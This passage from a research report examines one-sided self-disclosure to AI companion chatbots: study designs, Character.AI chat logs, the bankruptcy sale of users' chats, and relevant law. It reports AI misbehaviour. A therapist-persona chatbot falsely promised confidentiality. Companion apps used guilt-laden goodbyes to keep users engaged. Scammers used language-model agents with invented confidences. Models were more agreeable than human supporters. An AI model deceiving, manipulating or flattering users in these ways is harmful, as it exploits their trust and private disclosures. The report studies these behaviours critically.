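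A survey could also compare AI relationships directly with human ones. Long-distance couples would be a better comparison than most, because they also spend much of their time talking through a screen. If they felt closer than people with AI partners did, the lack of physical contact would be a less likely explanation. But the survey would need to be large, because with 50 people per group it could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.56 or more. And since people choose their relationships, any difference could also come from the kind of person who chooses each.

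### How companion products talk about themselves

Replika has no life to reveal, but it still produces sentences about one. Interviews in which its users describe one-sided bonds therefore don't prove that people can grow close to an AI that reveals nothing.

The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant With My Babies* describes a study in which Replika users told researchers about marriages, pregnancies and shared children in their role play. As the headline suggests, the chatbot was sometimes the pregnant partner. A chatbot that announces its pregnancy is disclosing something about itself, although the users understood that this was fiction. One 62-year-old man said "the emotional connection is real, even though intellectually I know she is an AI".

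Invented disclosure works differently in role play than in most experiments. Oh and colleagues wrote the career setbacks that their chatbot described, and users could only choose between profiles. In role play, the user helps write the story. If she proposes to her Replika and it accepts, the engagement is a fact about its "life" that she helped to invent. She can't feel deceived by it, and she may value it partly because she made it up. Collaboration might explain this kind of closeness better than mutual vulnerability does, since two novelists who write a book together also become attached to something they know is untrue.

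The three cases this report separates are therefore hard to find in pure form among companion products. Replika's users describe both invented disclosures and plain emotional support. Kuki mixed invented facts with true ones, sometimes within a few lines. The closest example of an AI that says nothing about itself is the assistant in Akbulut's five-day trial, but it is not a companion product.

### What donated chat logs add

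Chat logs could show what chatbots say to the people who feel close to them. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, uses logs from Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to chatbots with their own personas. According to Stanford University (2026), Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao surveyed 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated complete transcripts. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports that these users donated nearly 465,000 messages from more than 4,600 chats, or about 100 messages per chat and 19 chats per donor.

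The sample sessions in the study's supplement vary widely. One resembles one-sided disclosure: a user tells a chatbot confidant about a difficult childhood and neglectful parents, and it offers sympathy without judging. In others, the chatbot plays a rebellious child, a romantic partner or a goblin girl who has swapped bodies with a prince. In one debate, the user challenges the chatbot about its personal life and morals. An average across all these sessions describes how people use Character.AI rather than how they respond to an AI that reveals nothing.

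Users in the logs may be inventing disclosures too, which is rarely a problem in experiments. The researchers used a language model to label the type and level of self-disclosure in the messages. In one sample session, a user describes their own experience of making high-purity methamphetamine, which the researchers reasonably classified as dark role play. In another, classified as emotional support, a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on their legacy in an ongoing conflict, which could be a real family dispute but sounds more like fantasy fiction.

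A label based on the words alone can't always separate a person from the character they are playing, and even a human reader might struggle to. Someone who plays a disgraced knight may be finding a way to talk about a lost promotion, or may just enjoy the role. If the labels count much of this role-play as real disclosure, they will overstate how much users reveal about themselves and make any link between disclosure and closeness harder to detect.

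The people who donated logs were also more likely to be single, had used the service for longer and had lower well-being than those who didn't. They reported more self-disclosure to chatbots, which is surprising, since they had more private material to expose. They used chatbots more intensively according to the supplement's text, but less intensively according to its table.

To correct for this, the researchers used a Heckman selection model. It estimates each person's chance of donating from their age, gender, relationship status and time on the service, then uses that estimate to adjust the analysis of those who did. The method works best when it includes a factor that affects whether people donate but doesn't directly affect the outcome. Age and being single may well affect both donation and well-being, so the correction may be incomplete.

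### Who stays, and who was close to begin with

Self-selection can make closeness appear to grow when nobody has become any closer. As an invented example, suppose 100 people download a companion chatbot. Twenty of them feel close to it and choose 5 on the IOS scale, and the other 80 choose 2, so the average is 2.6. Six months later, two of the 20 have quit, along with 64 of the 80. The average among the remaining users is

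(18 × 5 + 16 × 2) / 34 ≈ 3.6.

The average rating has risen by a full point, although no one has changed their mind. This problem is most extreme in interviews with established users, because those who found the chatbot hollow have already left. Akbulut and colleagues avoided it by analysing only the people who completed all five sessions, so the average could rise only if some people's ratings rose.

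However, removing self-selection has a drawback, because most people in a randomized trial would never have chosen a companion chatbot, and their average response is weak evidence of how those who do choose one respond. The Replika users who told Nikolajczyk and colleagues about their relationships are the people whose closeness needs explaining, and research still lacks a trial with such users. A company could invite existing users to let it switch off their chatbot's claims about itself for one randomly chosen month, while keeping its warmth and memory the same. Some users might not notice the change, while others might feel that they had lost someone.

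Reverse causation is a separate difficulty, because people also disclose more to those they already like. Loneliness may also be both a cause and an effect of chatbot use. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for company, and that use seemed to make them lonelier.

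Repeated measurements can help to separate the two directions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest cross-lagged panel models, which use each day's ratings to predict the next day's:

closeness today = a × closeness yesterday + b × disclosure yesterday + error

disclosure today = c × disclosure yesterday + g × closeness yesterday + error

If b is positive and g is close to zero, disclosure seems to come before closeness. If the reverse is true, people seem to open up because they already feel close. The models are still not as good as random assignment at showing cause, because a bad week at work could make the woman disclose more on Tuesday and feel more in need of company on Wednesday, without the disclosure causing the need.

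### Fondness, intensity and attachment

The studies are also hard to combine because they rarely measure the same thing. Only two of the longitudinal trials used the IOS scale. The Character.AI study used a seven-item intensity scale, which averages minutes of use per day with items such as being sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. Users agreed fairly strongly with that item (an average of 5.0 out of seven), but less with one about feeling out of touch after some time away (3.6). Many people would be sorry to lose a favourite game, so the first item alone is weak evidence of closeness to a partner.

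The word "attachment" causes the most confusion. In everyday use it means fondness, but in psychology it usually means a bond in which people turn to someone when they are distressed, feel safer knowing that person is there, and suffer when they are separated. The standard example is a child's bond with a parent, and many adults have a similar bond with a partner.

Questionnaires about fondness, or about how often people use a chatbot, can't establish attachment in this stricter sense. Behavior would be better evidence, such as whether people turn to the chatbot first after bad news and how they react when it is unavailable. If the woman who lost the promotion finally tells her husband and he takes it badly, whether she turns to the chatbot next would matter more than how warmly she rates it.

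## Harms when only one side has something to reveal

If the woman turns to the chatbot after her husband takes the news badly, the chat log will record her shame about the promotion, the argument that followed and whatever she writes about her marriage. She will know nothing comparable about the chatbot or the people who run it.

When two friends confide in each other, each could embarrass the other, so both have a reason to keep quiet. This protection is imperfect, since people do gossip about friends who know their secrets. A user who confides in a chatbot lacks even this protection, because if the chatbot replies with a story about losing a job, repeating that story would hurt nobody.

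Someone who confides in a chatbot is also confiding in the company that stores the chats. In Sandra Petronio's theory of private information, a person who hears a secret becomes its co-owner, and the two people work out who else may know. A chatbot user instead accepts a privacy policy, usually before typing anything she would want to hide, and the company that wrote the policy can change it.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

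On 12 October 2026, the company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, according to the court notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It planned to sell or license nearly everything it owned, including its users' conversations, many of them sensitive. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes private chats about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, and characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

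Some characters had also promised to keep these conversations secret. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that when consumer groups tested one that posed as a therapist, it wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, found that the chatbot told users who asked that it would share nothing without their permission, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). But the company's privacy policy, which it had updated in July while looking for a buyer, allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold.

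The company may not have intended these promises. A language model playing a therapist would probably write them anyway, because real therapists make them. But a real therapist has a legal duty of confidentiality, whereas the character had no control over what happened to the chats.

In November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the first bidder for the platform, with an offer of $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the signed contract, which required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent and protecting the buyer from liability for past conversations. Character.AI's assurances about consent and privacy would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

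The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) announced that 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to auction Character.AI users' chats. The plan covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Joshua Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reports that the buyer would also get location-related data and the risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of chats that people wrote as minors or that contained sensitive data. They also objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). By then the court had ordered that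 an independent privacy ombudsman be appointed to advise it on any sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a higher bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that the buyer would receive no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The sale still needs the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

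Excluding minors' accounts meets only part of the objection. It does nothing for adults, and it isn't clear that it covers a 19-year-old's chats from when she was 16, or a child who gave a false age when signing up. For the remaining US accounts, the winning bid works out at roughly

$32 million / (21 − 2.1) million ≈ $1.70 each,

even if the brand, the app and the AI models were worth nothing. Someone who has spent a year confiding in a character would probably value her chats at much more than that, but she has no say in the price.

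So far, the documented harm is that users have lost control of what they revealed. These records contain no evidence that a buyer has misused a chat. Deleting everything would also hurt some users, because a character without its history may no longer feel like the same companion. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst quoted by Smalley, suggests that users should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. People who want to keep their companion could then do so without deciding for everyone else.

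### Invented confidences as a means of influence

Sharing a real secret builds trust partly because the speaker takes a risk, but an invented secret can give the same impression without that risk. Whoever invents it can also tailor it to the listener, then use the listener's honest reply to make up the next one.

Suppose a scammer tells the woman that he too lost a promotion and hid it from his wife. She may reply with details of her own marriage and finances. He then knows roughly how much money she has and that she can't easily ask her husband for advice. He has risked nothing, but she now feels that they have been equally open with each other.

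Fraudsters used this technique long before chatbots. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the most common lie in romance scams reported in 2022 was that the scammer or someone close to them was sick, hurt or in jail. Nearly 70,000 people reported such scams that year, with losses of $1.3 billion.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders and found that scam organizations already used language models widely. In the researchers' week-long blinded test, 46% of people complied with an AI agent's request, compared with 18% for human operators. The test didn't isolate the effect of made-up personal stories, so it doesn't show how much they contributed to the difference.

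There is also some evidence that invented disclosures keep users engaged. On the Korean platform that Jeong and Jung studied, characters who mentioned imaginary friends got more interaction. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that when users said goodbye, more than a third of companion apps' replies used tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. Some implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, which is an invented disclosure of a need. In the paper's experiments, manipulative farewells made people stay and write more, but out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

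The greater fear is that companies will deliberately invent confidences to extract users' secrets, then use the secrets to sell things to those users. This is already technically possible. Oh and colleagues had a model generate a past that matched each user's problem, and a salesman could do the same. But Oh's users felt a stronger bond without disclosing more overall, and people disclosed less to Pineda's more talkative robot. A chatbot's invented story may therefore be better at winning goodwill than at drawing out information, although a fraudster may need only the goodwill.

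### How models treat someone who has opened up

Disclosures can also change how a model responds to the person who made them. They can change a friend's response too, but people may know enough about a friend to allow for that. If a woman's friend once resigned in anger after being passed over for promotion, the woman can discount that friend's advice to resign. She has no such history by which to judge a chatbot's advice.

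*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of earlier disclosures by giving models the same message after different conversations. Another language model simulated the users, using 42 personas that each combined a topic, such as career or family, with a vulnerability, such as shame or fear of abandonment. The researchers controlled how personal each message was on a four-level scale, from public facts to emotional vulnerability.

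In one comparison, the user either opened up gradually or made deep disclosures throughout. In the other, the user either started deep and became more superficial or stayed superficial throughout. The researchers then added the same test messages, one at each level of depth, and three language models scored the replies on 26 behaviours. With four models under test, this gave

4 models × 26 behaviours × 4 depths × 2 comparisons = 832 tests.

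The replies differed significantly in 119 of these (14.3%). The researchers corrected for multiple testing to keep false positives to about 5% of significant results, so perhaps six of the 119 are spurious. History most affected whether the model accepted or challenged the user's framing of a situation, which changed in 18 of 32 tests.

In one example, a user said they were focusing on work and climbing. The model called this plan "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy" when the user had opened up gradually, but a "shield" against what they were "really" feeling when the user had made deep disclosures throughout.

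In the example, the model challenged the woman more after a longer history of deep disclosure, so opening up doesn't always make models more flattering. Neither praise nor challenge is always better. If she says she is throwing herself into a new project, she may be recovering well or avoiding her husband, and a perceptive friend might raise the second possibility. But she can't easily tell which of her earlier messages led to the challenge, or whether the model would have praised the same plan if she had said less.

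Kwok and colleagues also tested which features of the earlier conversation mattered.

| What differed in the earlier conversation | Significant differences in replies |
|---|---|
| Depth and number of deep turns together | 85 of 416 (20.4%) |
| Position of the deepest disclosure | 8 of 375 (2.1%) |
| How deep the deepest disclosure was | 13 of 832 (1.6%) |
| Average depth, with the same deepest point | 10 of 1,248 (0.8%) |
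| Order of the disclosures | 6 of 832 (0.7%) |

A single painful admission therefore seems to matter less than a long series of them. But the comparison with the largest effect changed the depth, duration and recency of the user's disclosures together, so it can't show which was responsible.

The effects persisted after the deep part of a conversation ended. Just after that part, 38 behaviours across the four models differed from those in conversations that had been superficial throughout. After four superficial messages, 30 still differed, though the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size. One simulated user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to scheduling. When the user later needed to find a project rubric, the model advised them to "ask a trusted adult, teacher, or counselor to help locate it" if searching set off another attack.

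Some people would find that considerate, but others would feel they could no longer mention homework without being treated as a patient. Human supporters seem to move on more readily. In one real conversation the researchers examined, the supporter reassured someone anxious about failing a test, then asked what their score was. All eight models in this part of the study also agreed with people more than human supporters did, and did more to keep them engaged.

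These results are evidence about what models write, not about harm to users. No real person talked to the models in the experiments on history, and the researchers didn't ask anyone whether the replies seemed attentive or intrusive. Three of the four models in those experiments also served as the judges, so any problems that these models all tend to miss could have affected the scores.

### The case for a partner that needs nothing back

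For some people, the main danger in confiding is that the listener knows other people in their life. A teenager who thinks he is gay may not trust any friend whose parents know his. An employee who is considering reporting her manager can't safely tell a colleague. A chatbot isn't part of either person's social circle. People also worried less about being judged when they thought support came from an AI.

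A friend who responds to the woman's news with a story about his divorce may need comforting too, and she may not have the energy to comfort him that night.

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, one of the sale's strongest opponents, said that children tell chatbots they are lonely, scared or hurting when they haven't told their parents or friends (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). He argued that nobody should sell those words. But if some of these children would otherwise tell no one, the chatbot may be doing them some good, particularly if it helps them work up to telling an adult. It may do harm if it makes telling an adult seem unnecessary.

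Confiding in a company also carries different risks from confiding in a friend. A friend is more likely to let something slip, but will usually reveal only one secret to a few people. A company may be less likely to expose any particular user, but if it does, strangers could get everything she ever typed. A woman whose greatest fear is that her husband will find out might reasonably prefer to confide in the company.

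I think this argument justifies one-sided disclosure, but not how companies currently handle what users disclose. Counselling is also one-sided, and clients can accept that because their counsellors have professional duties to them. A chatbot would keep most of the benefit with much less of the risk if it stored conversations only on the user's device, or if the company that owned it could not sell them without the user's consent.

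### What the law requires

Most law on companion chatbots so far concerns telling people they are talking to an AI. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to give a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI. By default, it must also remind the minor of this, and to take a break, at least every three hours. Operators must also have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users, and people injured by a violation can sue. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires notices for users of all ages at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues.

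Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The duty does not apply where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, so an app that openly sells AI companions might be exempt.

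A chatbot could comply with all of these rules and still tell the woman an invented story about losing a promotion, because the rules require honesty about what the chatbot is but don't address whether its stories about itself are true. Notices are also unlikely to remove the appeal of such stories, since knowing that a partner is an AI seems to reduce closeness only slightly.

A few other rules cover some invented disclosures. Article 5 of the AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An invented illness that persuades a lonely user to hand over her savings could meet that test, but an invented sister who keeps her chatting for another half hour probably wouldn't. California's AB 489 forbids AI systems to imply that their health advice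 comes from a licensed professional, so it covers a chatbot's false claim to be a licensed psychologist but not its invented childhood.

General laws against fraud and deceptive business practices also apply. According to Hong, the states in the Character.AI case argued that the platform couldn't change hands without the safeguards that consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require. A company could reply that adults who have seen the notice know a character's life is fictional. This is a reasonable defence of role play, and banning all invented memories would take away fiction that many users want and help to write.

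A promise of confidentiality is different from the rest of the story, even when a fictional therapist makes it. A user can enjoy hearing about an imaginary sister without believing the sister exists, but a user who believes the conversation is private may reveal things she would otherwise have kept to herself. Lawmakers could prohibit false statements about what happens to users' data without restricting other parts of the fiction.
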